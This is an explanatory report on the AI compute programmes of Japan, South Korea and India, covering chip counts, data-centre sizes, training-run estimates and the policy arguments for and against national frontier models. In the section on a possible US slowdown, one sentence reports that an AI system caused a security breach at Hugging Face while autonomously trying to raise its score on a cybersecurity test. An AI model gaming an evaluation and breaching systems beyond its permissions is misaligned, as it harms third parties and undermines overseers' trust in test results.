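# Sovereign AI compute in Japan, South Korea and India, and whether it could carry a frontier training run

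## What the three programmes are and what a frontier training run requires

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build and run artificial intelligence on infrastructure it controls, though people still disagree about how much control is enough. Governments began to spend heavily on it in the mid-2020s, when a handful of companies in the United States and China were making nearly all the most capable models. Japan, South Korea and India each have a programme that installs large numbers of AI chips domestically, partly with public money and partly by steering private investment. The programmes differ a good deal in who buys the chips and who can use them.

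Japan's main effort is FRONTia, a five-year economy ministry project to build foundation models for robots and industry. A foundation model is a large general model, trained from scratch, that others adapt to their own uses. The ministry funds the project, and Noetra, a company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, does the work with the public research institute AIST. When the plan became public in December 2025, the government intended to contribute about ¥1 trillion (a little over $6 billion). Japan's existing AI machines have several owners. SoftBank runs clusters for itself and for paying customers, and AIST runs a public cluster where outside researchers and firms can book time.

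In October 2025 Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the world's AI chips, promised to supply South Korea with about 260,000 of them, the figure for which the country's programme is best known. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver are to buy most of these chips for their own factories and services. The government's share is for universities, start-ups and the teams building national models, and part of it is to come through the National AI Computing Center, a public-private data centre.

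The Indian government mostly subsidises the use of AI chips instead of buying them. Its IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion (then about $1.25 billion), pays part of the rent on chips that private data-centre companies own. Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies can apply for time on these chips.

### Chips, clusters and pools

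All three programmes report their size in GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images for video games, but the chips also suit the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have progressed from the H100 to the B200 and B300 (both of the Blackwell generation) and then to Rubin, with each generation much faster than the last. Ten thousand B300s therefore have far more computing power than ten thousand H100s. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most widely used public data on AI computing, accounts for this by converting GPU counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

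A language model is a file of billions of numbers, and training sets those numbers. The GPUs run text through the model, measure how far off its predictions were and make a small correction to every number, then repeat this a very large number of times. During inference, the finished model computes an answer to a user's question.

These two jobs make very different demands on a network. In training, thousands of GPUs each process a slice of the text, then combine their corrections before starting the next round, so that every copy of the model stays the same. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s, and each round took around six seconds. The model has 405 billion parameters, so at four bytes per parameter the corrections come to about 1.6 terabytes. Chips inside a well-built data centre can exchange that much in a second or so. Over a single 100-gigabit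 line between two cities, the exchange would take about two minutes, and the GPUs would spend nearly all their time waiting.

Unlike training, inference doesn't require copies of the model to exchange data with each other. Each copy fits on a single server or rack, so an operator can spread copies across twenty cities with almost no loss in performance.

A cluster is a set of GPUs on one site, joined by a network fast enough to train a single model together. A GPU pool is spread across several owners or several sites, and users rent portions of it. A pool of 50,000 GPUs may be excellent for inference and hundreds of small training jobs but unable to carry one large run.

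A frontier training run can span more than one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. But companies of that size can plan their sites together and connect them with many dedicated fibre lines. Training across machines that belong to a dozen unrelated owners would be much harder.

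### How large the largest runs are

The size of a training run is the total amount of arithmetic in it, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ is 1 followed by 26 zeros. The total depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in a real run (often around 40 per cent).

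Leading labs now rarely publish this total, so outsiders estimate it. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI counts the operations directly if a lab has disclosed the model's design and the amount of training data. Otherwise it works from the hardware and the length of the run, and if those are missing too, it infers a figure from how well the model performs. Each estimate has an error range, which in either direction is a factor of 3 when the lab has given solid technical details, 10 when the inputs come from leaks or from the size of a data centre, and 31 when the figure is little more than a good guess.

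The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP and still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is still a serious undertaking, but it is no longer at the frontier. Grok 3 was the first model to pass that threshold, in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects about 30 models to have passed it by the start of 2027.

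There has probably been a larger run since Grok 4. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it trained in its biggest run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had never before trained on that many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number and said the chips were Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). He added that 400,000 were planned for what comes next.

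OpenAI has not given a FLOP figure for Astra, but we can make a rough estimate. When another 100,800 B300 chips started up at the Texas site on 1 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) recorded an increase of 255,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. At that rate, 100,000 Blackwells are equivalent to 250,000 H100s, each of which does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run would then have used about 4×10²⁶ FLOP if it lasted two months at 30 per cent utilisation, or about 1.6×10²⁷ if it lasted six months at 40 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because Blackwell chips work faster in less precise number formats. The estimate roughly agrees with an older rule of thumb from Epoch AI researcher Josh You, who told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs.

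Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. At that rate, a frontier run in December 2026, seventeen months after Grok 4, would use about 5×10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody has disclosed a run of that size, but it is physically possible. A site with a million H100-equivalents would perform about 4×10²⁷ FLOP if it did nothing else for four months at 40 per cent utilisation.

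A reasonable reference point for a frontier-scale training run in December 2026 is 10²⁷ FLOP, with a low figure of 5×10²⁶ and a high one of 5×10²⁷. A run in the low-to-middle part of that range would need roughly 100,000 Blackwell GPUs on one network for several months.

Even that understates what a lab needs, because these figures cover only the final run. Labs first run experiments to learn what is worth training at full size, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out. At the leading labs, these experiments use most of the computing that goes into research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Labs also need computing to serve users. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and by the end of that year it had access to about 1.7 million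 H100-equivalents (the range is 1.25 to 2.2 million). SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet among the five leading US labs, at about 600,000. When OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, tying up half of them for three months on a single run would have been "pretty irresponsible", according to You's comment to Transformer. A country that owned exactly enough chips for one frontier-scale run would be far more constrained, because the run would occupy all of them.

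### The largest sites

Data centres are easier to observe than training runs because they show up in satellite images and building permits. The table lists the four largest US sites by electrical power in November 2026. All figures are for capacity already running.

| Site | Owner | Main users | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
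| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 946 | 1.1–1.5 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1.02 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These numbers are also estimates, from Epoch AI. Where the type and number of chips are known, Epoch AI multiplies the count by the power that each chip's server draws. Otherwise, it infers power from the cooling equipment visible on the site, which is less reliable. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times out of five. The range for Colossus 2 reflects two Epoch AI figures, 1.1 million H100-equivalents in *Colossus 2* (2026) and 1.5 million on the institute's trends dashboard.

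Each row may also overstate the size of a possible training run. Epoch AI notes that the buildings on a site "may or may not be networked together", and operators often divide a site among many jobs and several customers. Astra's 100,000 GPUs were a fraction of what Abilene now holds.

According to 이 (2026), in *韓, AIDC 체급 키웠다...기가와트급 글로벌 경쟁 '첫발'*, an article in the business daily Financial News, training a giant model from scratch in effect requires a single gigawatt-size cluster. This claim, which is current in South Korea, is too strict for 2026. The 100,800 chips that started up at Abilene in November added 206 megawatts, so a run on Astra's scale needs about a fifth of a gigawatt. The claim looks much better as a guess about the end of the decade.

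Epoch AI's table of large data centres, compiled around the middle of 2026, lists no sites in Japan, South Korea or India. The table extends to 2028 and includes sites in Malaysia, Indonesia, China, Portugal and the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI does not claim to have found every site, and it finds smaller ones harder to spot, so the omission does not prove that the three countries have none. It does suggest that they were unlikely to have a running site close to the size of those above.

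### Why the target moves

Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which slightly more than triples it each year. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) described the leading machines as having more than 100,000 chips. By November 2026, the Abilene site had over 300,000 B300s. Electricity demand grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, roughly twice the present record.

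This matters for judging national plans because they mostly concern future capacity. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be 25 times larger at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2026, or about 2.5×10²⁸ FLOP. A national cluster that opened in December 2028 and was as powerful as the one that trained Astra would match today's frontier, but in the time Astra took to train, it could do only about 4 per cent of a leading run at that point.

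There are decent reasons to expect slower growth than that. Part of the past increase came from lengthening runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI argues that this has to stop at around nine months, because beyond that a lab would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. Planned construction also falls short of the trend. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would be about 3.3 times the size of Colossus 2 (on the lower estimate) after a year and a half, whereas doubling every seven months would give nearly six times. In late October Epoch AI cut its projection for another large site, at Cedar Rapids in Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

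But even if training runs grew only as fast as the largest planned sites, the frontier at the end of 2028 would be about five times today's, and the country with its Astra-sized cluster would be at 20 per cent of it. Labs could also make up the difference by training across several sites at once. An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimates that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade.

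### Three separate questions

Ministers and companies that say a country will be able to train its own frontier model tend to combine three different claims. One is that the country's chips could carry the run. This is an engineering question that depends on how many GPUs share one fast network, whether they have power, and whether they can be kept free for months. A country's total computing capacity is a poor guide to this. SpaceXAI had only about a third as much computing as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet it did the largest training run with a public estimate, presumably because it was willing to put so much of its computing into one model.

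Whether the country could use the chips in that way depends on who owns them and what the contracts allow. The company using a chip often doesn't own it and may not be based in the country where it is located. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on, as Epoch AI points out, and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and others. Malaysia hosts the fifth-largest site in the world by power, at 473 megawatts, but no leading lab is Malaysian. A government that wants half a year on a big cluster has to own it, hold a contractual right to it, or outbid its current users. The three programmes give their governments different degrees of control, since India's rent subsidy gives the state much less say over a chip than buying it would.

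A country with enough hardware would still need teams that could turn the run into a leading model. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and got a better model. Brockman described harnessing more than 100,000 GPUs as "a real engineering challenge", even though OpenAI had been building up to it for a decade. Much of the skill comes from the experiments that precede a big run, and outsiders never hear about most of them. A national team that has a large cluster for three months, and little compute before or after, can run few such experiments beforehand and gets only one attempt.

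## The view that one of these countries could train at the frontier

South Korea comes closest of the three to aiming at the frontier. Its government wants to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, and President Lee Jae-myung's administration has pledged 150 trillion won (over $100 billion) of public and private investment in AI during its term. OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025), a policy paper addressed to that government, describes the official vision as globally competitive models that learn from Korean data, run on Korean infrastructure and reflect Korean institutions and values.

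"Top three" could mean many things. The Stanford ranking that OpenAI cites placed South Korea seventh of 36 countries in 2024. It combines 42 indicators, so a country could climb it without ever training a leading model. Lee has also argued publicly for more than building models. On 24 July 2026 he spoke in San Francisco alongside the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and proposed a multitrillion-dollar push into AI chips, very large data centres and physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. In a meeting with Jensen Huang that day, he described South Korea as a future hub of the global AI supply chain. South Korea could prosper in that role by selling to companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

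The firmest official commitment comes from South Korea, where the government opened a competition in June 2025 to find a national foundation model. The science ministry set a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best recent models. The target does not specify how much computing would be used to train the model.

### Japan's third option and India's own models

Noetra launched in Tokyo on 16 July 2026. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, said at the launch that it would offer the world a true "third option" beside American and Chinese AI, according to a report by Taiwan's 台灣產經新聞網, *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). An expert panel has proposed that Japan aim for a position in AI second only to the United States and China, according to 張's *繞著地球看AI* (2026).

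Tamba's main reason is continuity of supply. In a statement quoted by Asia Times, he said a factory could stop if a foreign model ran its production line and a change in foreign law suddenly restricted the model's use. NEDO, the state agency that funds the work, adds an economic reason. Japanese developers build their specialised models on foreign ones, and NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* links this to a growing deficit in digital trade.

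In a written statement in Noetra's launch announcement, Tamba spoke of making Japan a global leader in physical AI. Asia Times reports that the company doesn't aim to compete with the developers of advanced general models. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, said at the launch that Japan still has difficulty competing with the most advanced models, according to the economy ministry's AI development programme, GENIAC (2026). It was the supplier, Nvidia (2026), that promised "massive scale for frontier AI training" at Noetra's planned site, and said the site would support models with a trillion parameters as it grew. But a parameter count is a poor guide to the size of a training run, which also depends on how much data the model learns from.

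In India the ambition goes back at least to June 2023, when the investor Rajan Anandan asked OpenAI's Sam Altman at an event in Delhi whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build something substantial. Altman said it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI at training foundation models, and that they should try anyway. C. P. Gurnani, who then ran the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra, publicly accepted the challenge. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would build its own foundation model. In July 2026 he told industry leaders that India would expand its computing capacity because this was "the need of the hour", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026), but he didn't say that the new capacity was for a frontier run.

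### The argument for training at home

The most developed case comes from analysts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, published it on 1 September 2026. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments increasingly depend on US frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic or the US government can withdraw them.
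2. Open models, which anyone can download and run, don't remove the danger, because their developers can tighten the licences or stop releasing new ones.
3. The only complete protection is to pretrain a model yourself and run it on your own GPUs. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.)
4. South Korea is the clear leader among countries trying to do this.
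5. A decent model costs less than most people think, so every major country can afford one.

There is good evidence that countries can lose access to frontier models. The US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra were also delayed. Kan and colleagues expect further restrictions and think it plausible that both companies will eventually stop selling access to their most capable models. How much a country loses depends on the gap between the model it can no longer use and the best one it still has, so a temporary ban does little harm if the next-best model is nearly as good.

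Open models keep that gap smaller than the argument suggests. A developer can stop releasing models, but it can't take back one that a Korean company has already downloaded. The article's example of a tightening licence is the one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It requires businesses that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement before offering K3. That requirement would affect a Korean cloud provider, but as described it wouldn't affect a ministry or a carmaker running the model for its own use.

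The more serious worry is that future models may not be released openly. Kan and colleagues imagine a company in 2028 that has to keep its data on its own premises and is stuck with a 2027 model because nobody has released a better one. This could well happen, but a model trained at home would help that company only if it were better than the last open one, and the best South Korean model in their comparison still trailed the leading Chinese open models. For now, a country that lost access to US models would do better to download a Chinese model than to train its own.

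The argument leaves out a middle course, in which a country downloads an open model and keeps training it on its own GPUs. The country would still have to trust that the original developer had hidden nothing harmful in the model, which is a real objection for defence or intelligence work. For most other uses, this approach would be a much cheaper way to guard against being cut off.

Even a model pretrained entirely at home would leave the country dependent on US chips. South Korea's own AI chip companies, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, are behind Nvidia and AMD in software and in the number of chips deployed, as Kan and colleagues acknowledge. Still, this dependence is less immediate than relying on a US model, which Washington could cut off overnight. GPUs already in a Korean data centre could keep running a national model for years after the last shipment.

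### From a decent model to a frontier model

The claim about cost rests on Motif 3, a model from a South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 staff and $17 million in funding. Kan and colleagues call it the best open model from outside China. They estimate that its computing, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices. If that is even roughly right, almost any government could afford a decent national model, and Anandan's question about $10 million looks much less naive than it did in 2023.

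But the comparison is only with other open models, so it leaves out the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which those companies don't publish. The two US models that Motif 3 beat were Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to the same article, training open models isn't the core business of either company.

Motif's hardware falls far short of what a frontier run needs. The company has access to 768 B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform roughly 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP in a year spent on one model, about a fortieth of a frontier-scale run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if a less precise number format doubled the chips' speed, the total would be about a twentieth.

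Money is a smaller obstacle than the ratio suggests, because South Korea could afford the final run. If $15 million pays for about a year on Motif's cluster, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost around $600 million at the same price. This is more than the roughly $350 million budgeted for the whole national competition, but well under 1 per cent of the investment that Lee's government has pledged. The country would also need about 100,000 chips on one network, the right to reserve them for months, and a team that had already run large experiments. Motif 3 is evidence of talent, but we can infer very little from it about whether that team could operate a cluster 130 times larger.

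The argument shows that South Korea can make a good model, but its opening premise is about losing access to the best models, which a good national model would only partly replace. That may be enough for a bank's customer service or a ministry's document search. To replace Fable 5 or Astra on the hardest tasks they can do, South Korea would need a frontier model, and then a better one every few months. OpenAI's paper similarly says that the difficulty lies in keeping national models level with a fast-moving frontier. It recommends technological independence in fields tied to national security and partnerships with frontier labs elsewhere. The difficulty is real even though OpenAI would gain from those partnerships.

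### Memory chips and money

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI GPU and feed it data. Neither Japan nor India can match this asset. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could not have invented today's AI supercomputers without this memory. In principle, South Korea could ask for early access to the finished GPUs in return for supplying it.

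There is little sign so far that South Korea has obtained preferential supply from Nvidia. Kan and colleagues note that SK's public announcement with Nvidia discloses neither preferential allocation nor guaranteed volumes, though they think closer ties should make it easier for South Korea to plan. They also believe Nvidia has probably secured favourable memory prices and large volume commitments for 2027. If so, Nvidia has benefited at least as much from the relationship as South Korea. The article's subtitle names Nvidia as the winner and Hynix as the loser.

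South Korea's industrial wealth is stronger support for this view. SK, GS and Naver are to build most of a data-centre programme that the country announced in July at $919 billion, and Naver plans about 100,000 Rubin GPUs at a single site in Sejong. If that site were running today and had no other users, it could carry a run like Astra's. But it has only been announced, and companies that borrow on this scale need paying customers. Kan and colleagues expect much of the national capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. They still value the capacity as an option, because South Korea could turn more of it over to its own models if it ever had to. The value of that option depends on the leases, since a government can't easily reclaim a building that a foreign lab has rented for ten years.

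### If US labs slow down

A country could also catch up because the leaders had slowed down. This became less far-fetched in the summer of 2026. After a security breach led OpenAI to pause its own training, Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An AI system had caused the breach, at the AI company Hugging Face, while autonomously trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable, so that work on preventing risks would have time to keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The heads of other large AI companies supported the call (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). Atlantic Council's *What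 the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described their statements as commitments.

But Amodei was proposing a slower pace, and wrote that progress "will still seem fast". Construction has also continued, and the extra 100,800 chips at Abilene started up seven weeks after the essay appeared.

Even if frontier runs only doubled in size each year, an Astra-sized national cluster that opened in December 2028 could complete just 25 per cent of a leading run in the time Astra took to train. With fivefold annual growth, it could complete 4 per cent. It would reach the frontier only if the largest runs stayed at their present size for two years.

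Even then, the US labs would have spent those two years learning, because a lab that postpones its next big model can still use its chips for experiments. If Washington backed a slowdown because frontier models had become dangerous, it would also have an obvious reason to restrict the chips that let other countries build them. A slowdown would help South Korea most if the US labs held back while the US government continued to let Nvidia sell freely, and it isn't clear why both would happen at once.

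### What would count as failure

The South Korean competition has the clearest test, because it will have missed its own target if its winners fall well short of 95 per cent of the performance of the best recent models. How hard that target is depends on the benchmark, since 95 per cent is easy to reach on a test where most models get nearly full marks. The aim of becoming a top-three power is a much weaker test because the government can choose which ranking to use.

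Noetra plans to introduce a reasoning model in stages from the fiscal year that ends in March 2027, a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. It could meet all of these dates without coming near a frontier-scale training run. Tamba has called the venture a last chance for Japan, according to The Next Web's *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*, so he would presumably regard a robot model nobody adopted as a failure.

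Kan and colleagues' reasoning implies a threshold, though they don't set one. The case for a national model would weaken if US access stayed dependable and good open models kept appearing, and it would fail if national models fell so far behind that Korean companies preferred an old open model to a new domestic one. Once the large sites open, there will be a simpler test of their claim that South Korea could scale up when necessary: whether any owner gives a domestic team most of a site for several months when a US lab is offering to rent it.

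## The view that the programmes exist for local languages, industry and inference

Officials in Japan and India usually say their chips are meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, in local languages and at prices local users can afford. On this view, a frontier training run would be a poor use of the hardware, and a programme could succeed without attempting one. This view also fits South Korea's large companies, but it only partly fits the country's government.

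### The official purposes

Japan's goal comes from ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), the AI Robotics Strategy that a committee of ministries adopted in March. The ministries want Japan to hold more than 30 per cent of the world market for AI robots by 2040, or about ¥20 trillion out of ¥60 trillion. They also want 10 million AI robots working in Japan by then, in 18 fields that include shipbuilding, elderly care and farming. The first jobs are modest ones, such as inspecting sites, carrying goods, cleaning and loading pallets. Work that needs nimble fingers would follow in about 2030 or later.

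Under the strategy, companies are to put robots to work before the technology is perfected, collect data from them and use it to improve the models. FRONTia supplies the base layer. According to Nvidia, Noetra will release the weights of its pretrained models (the numbers set during training) to Japanese developers and companies so that they can build their own robot and factory systems on top. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* concludes that Japan "is not trying to build a frontier lab" and calls its bet on robots narrower and more plausible.

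The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) applies a similar view to the whole economy. It ranks the capacity to use AI, including computing, power and skilled people, above the capacity to develop models. Alongside physical AI, it favours "vertical AI", meaning systems for a single industry or kind of office work that learn from that workplace's data. To reduce the risk of losing access to foreign models, the government's AI service for its staff, which 180,000 officials use, is meant to avoid relying too heavily on any one supplier or model. Avoiding such dependence costs far less than pretraining a model in Japan, but it would help less if Washington restricted all the leading US models at once.

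In South Korea, the companies buying most of the 260,000 GPUs have industrial plans for them, which Nvidia (2025) listed when it announced the deal. Samsung wants to develop home robots and to simulate its chip factories so that it can raise their output. SK plans to do semiconductor research and to offer a cloud service where manufacturers can run simulations and robotics projects. Hyundai plans to train and test models for self-driving cars and smart factories. SK's and Naver's plans also include the RTX PRO 6000, a GPU that is good at simulation and inference but lacks the fast direct links between chips that large training runs rely on.

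The South Korean government's share, about 50,000 GPUs, is less closely tied to industry. In the same announcement, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, linked the deal to both manufacturing and the goal of becoming a top-three AI power.

India's official statements are the most explicit. The models funded by the IndiaAI Mission are meant to connect citizens with public services in many languages, through speech as well as text, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank. At Davos in January 2026, according to NE Herald, IT minister Vaishnaw said that "ROI doesn't come from creating a very large model" and that models of 20 or 50 billion parameters could do 95 per cent of the work. The state broadcaster, News On AIR (2026), reported a stronger claim, that small models already handle nearly 95 per cent of the world's AI work.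 Even if that is right, the remaining 5 per cent could account for a larger share of the value, because it could include most of the scientific research and difficult programming.

The minister now aims to make India the world's capital of AI applications, mainly in agriculture, health and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

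### Why a government might decline to chase the frontier

*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Indian finance ministry's annual Economic Survey for 2025–26, makes the fullest official argument against a frontier run. The ministry says that closing the gap with the leading labs would be prohibitively expensive and would mean copying an approach it considers increasingly unsustainable. Indian data centres compete with households and industry for electricity, water and capital. Small models built for particular tasks need much less of all three, and some can run on a phone.

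The ministry also simulated ten years of data-centre growth in India. In the simulation, operators first struggled to raise money, then spent most of the period waiting for GPUs. Easier credit brought more operators to the queue for chips sooner, but they then got stuck there. This was a stress test with assumed inputs, so it doesn't show whether the shortage will happen, but it does explain why the ministry prefers models that need few GPUs.

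The ministry concedes in a footnote that frontier efforts already under way in India will produce know-how that eventually helps the smaller models. This point deserves more than a footnote, because an engineer can't learn to run 10,000 chips together by adapting models on 50.

Depreciation strengthens the economic case. A GPU loses much of its value within a few years as faster generations arrive, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls every year. A government that wants a good translation system can therefore wait, or buy computing power gradually, and lose fairly little. The cost of staying at the frontier, however, has been rising, because the largest training runs have been growing faster than chips improve.

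### Compute or data

The physicist Nishant Sahdev (2026) goes further in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, arguing that if computing gets cheaper whether or not India pays for it, a subsidy mostly gives India that computing a few years sooner. Data in Indian languages is getting scarcer because machine-written text is filling the web and crowding out rare words and regional usage, elderly speakers are dying before anyone has recorded them, and privacy law is making it harder to collect new material. Sahdev would keep some subsidy for compute but spend additional money on paying people to record their languages and on digitising archives such as court records and the tapes of All India Radio.

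His budget figures are sound. The cabinet set aside about ₹45.7 billion of the mission's ₹103.7 billion, or 44 per cent, for computing capacity, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). The Takshashila Institution analysis, which Sahdev credits to Bharath Reddy, also puts compute at over 40 per cent and says the mission's other parts seem to get little funding attention.

But spending a large share on compute doesn't show that data is underfunded. Microphones and scanners cost much less than GPUs, and Sahdev doesn't estimate what his proposals would cost. He also writes as though India were buying chips that will soon be obsolete, when it mostly subsidises renting them. The chips' private owners bear the loss in value directly, although they presumably allow for it in the rent. Computing may not get cheaper in the short run either, since the Economic Survey warns that a shortage of memory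 chips is pushing costs up.

Spending on chips and the language goal are also less separate than Sahdev's title suggests. Takshashila Institution reports that by early 2026 the mission had paid out over ₹11 billion in compute subsidies, and that more than 85 per cent of this went to Indian generative models. Much of the money for chips therefore already serves the language goal. Sahdev's point about timing still holds despite these objections, because India can rent GPUs later but can't record people who have died by then.

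Japan's version of this argument concerns factories. In a July 2026 presentation on its AI policy, the economy ministry says that developers may be running out of internet data to train on, and that further progress will depend on data from workplaces. The ministry is subsidising efforts to collect this data. Kawasaki Heavy Industries and the robot makers Yaskawa and Fanuc are jointly recording about 5,000 hours of manual factory work, including touch and movement as well as video. Another project is filming about 10,000 hours of skilled housekeepers at work, from their point of view.

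But a US or Chinese company could pay for its own recordings, and Japan's ministries acknowledge in the ＡＩロボティクス戦略 that foreign companies with enormous capital are entering the market. Japan will keep its advantage only if it collects data faster than they do.

### Why a national-language model is cheap to train

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If an Indian company trained a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, the run would take about 1.8×10²⁴ FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of a frontier-scale run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could finish it in about seven weeks.

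Adapting an existing open model takes even less compute. The company could take a 30-billion-parameter model that already works well in English and train it further on 200 billion tokens of Indian-language text in about a day, using the same thousand chips. Japan's economy ministry is supporting similar work by the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, which is adapting an open model to Japanese institutions and customs at low cost, according to the ministry's presentation.

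India's programme is a suitable size for such work. By July 2026 it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report of Vaishnaw's answer to parliament. If every hour were on an H100, that would be enough to train about seven of the 30-billion-parameter models above, but only a little over 1 per cent of what a frontier-scale run would need.

These models are cheap because they are small and their developers expect less of them. A model that could do frontier-level research in Tamil would cost about as much as one that could do it in English. This puts the national developers at a disadvantage, because a US lab that has already paid to develop frontier-level capabilities can add Tamil at very little extra cost.

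### Whether national models win in their own languages

The evidence that local models handle local knowledge better than foreign ones is weak. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) found that Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model from the Indian start-up Sarvam, beat some larger general models on Indian cultural knowledge. But the test used only five samples per benchmark, and most of the differences between models weren't statistically significant. The foreign models in the comparison, such as Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, were also about two years old.

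A much larger test points the other way. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,471 questions about Indian history, law, culture and other subjects, taken mainly from textbooks and exam guides and translated into 19 Indian languages. It compares Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model with Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model of almost the same size. Gemma scored higher in every Indian language tested. In Hindi it answered 67 per cent correctly, against about 39 per cent for Sarvam's model, a figure calculated from its results by subject. Sarvam's model did worse in Hindi than in English, where it scored 49 per cent, while Gemma did better in Hindi.

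These results call for some caution because a US model, GPT-5.4 Mini, translated the questions and another Google model marked the answers. But Gemma still led Sarvam when Jain and colleagues marked the English answers by matching words instead. The highest score in English, 87 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, is less reliable because the same model helped write the questions.

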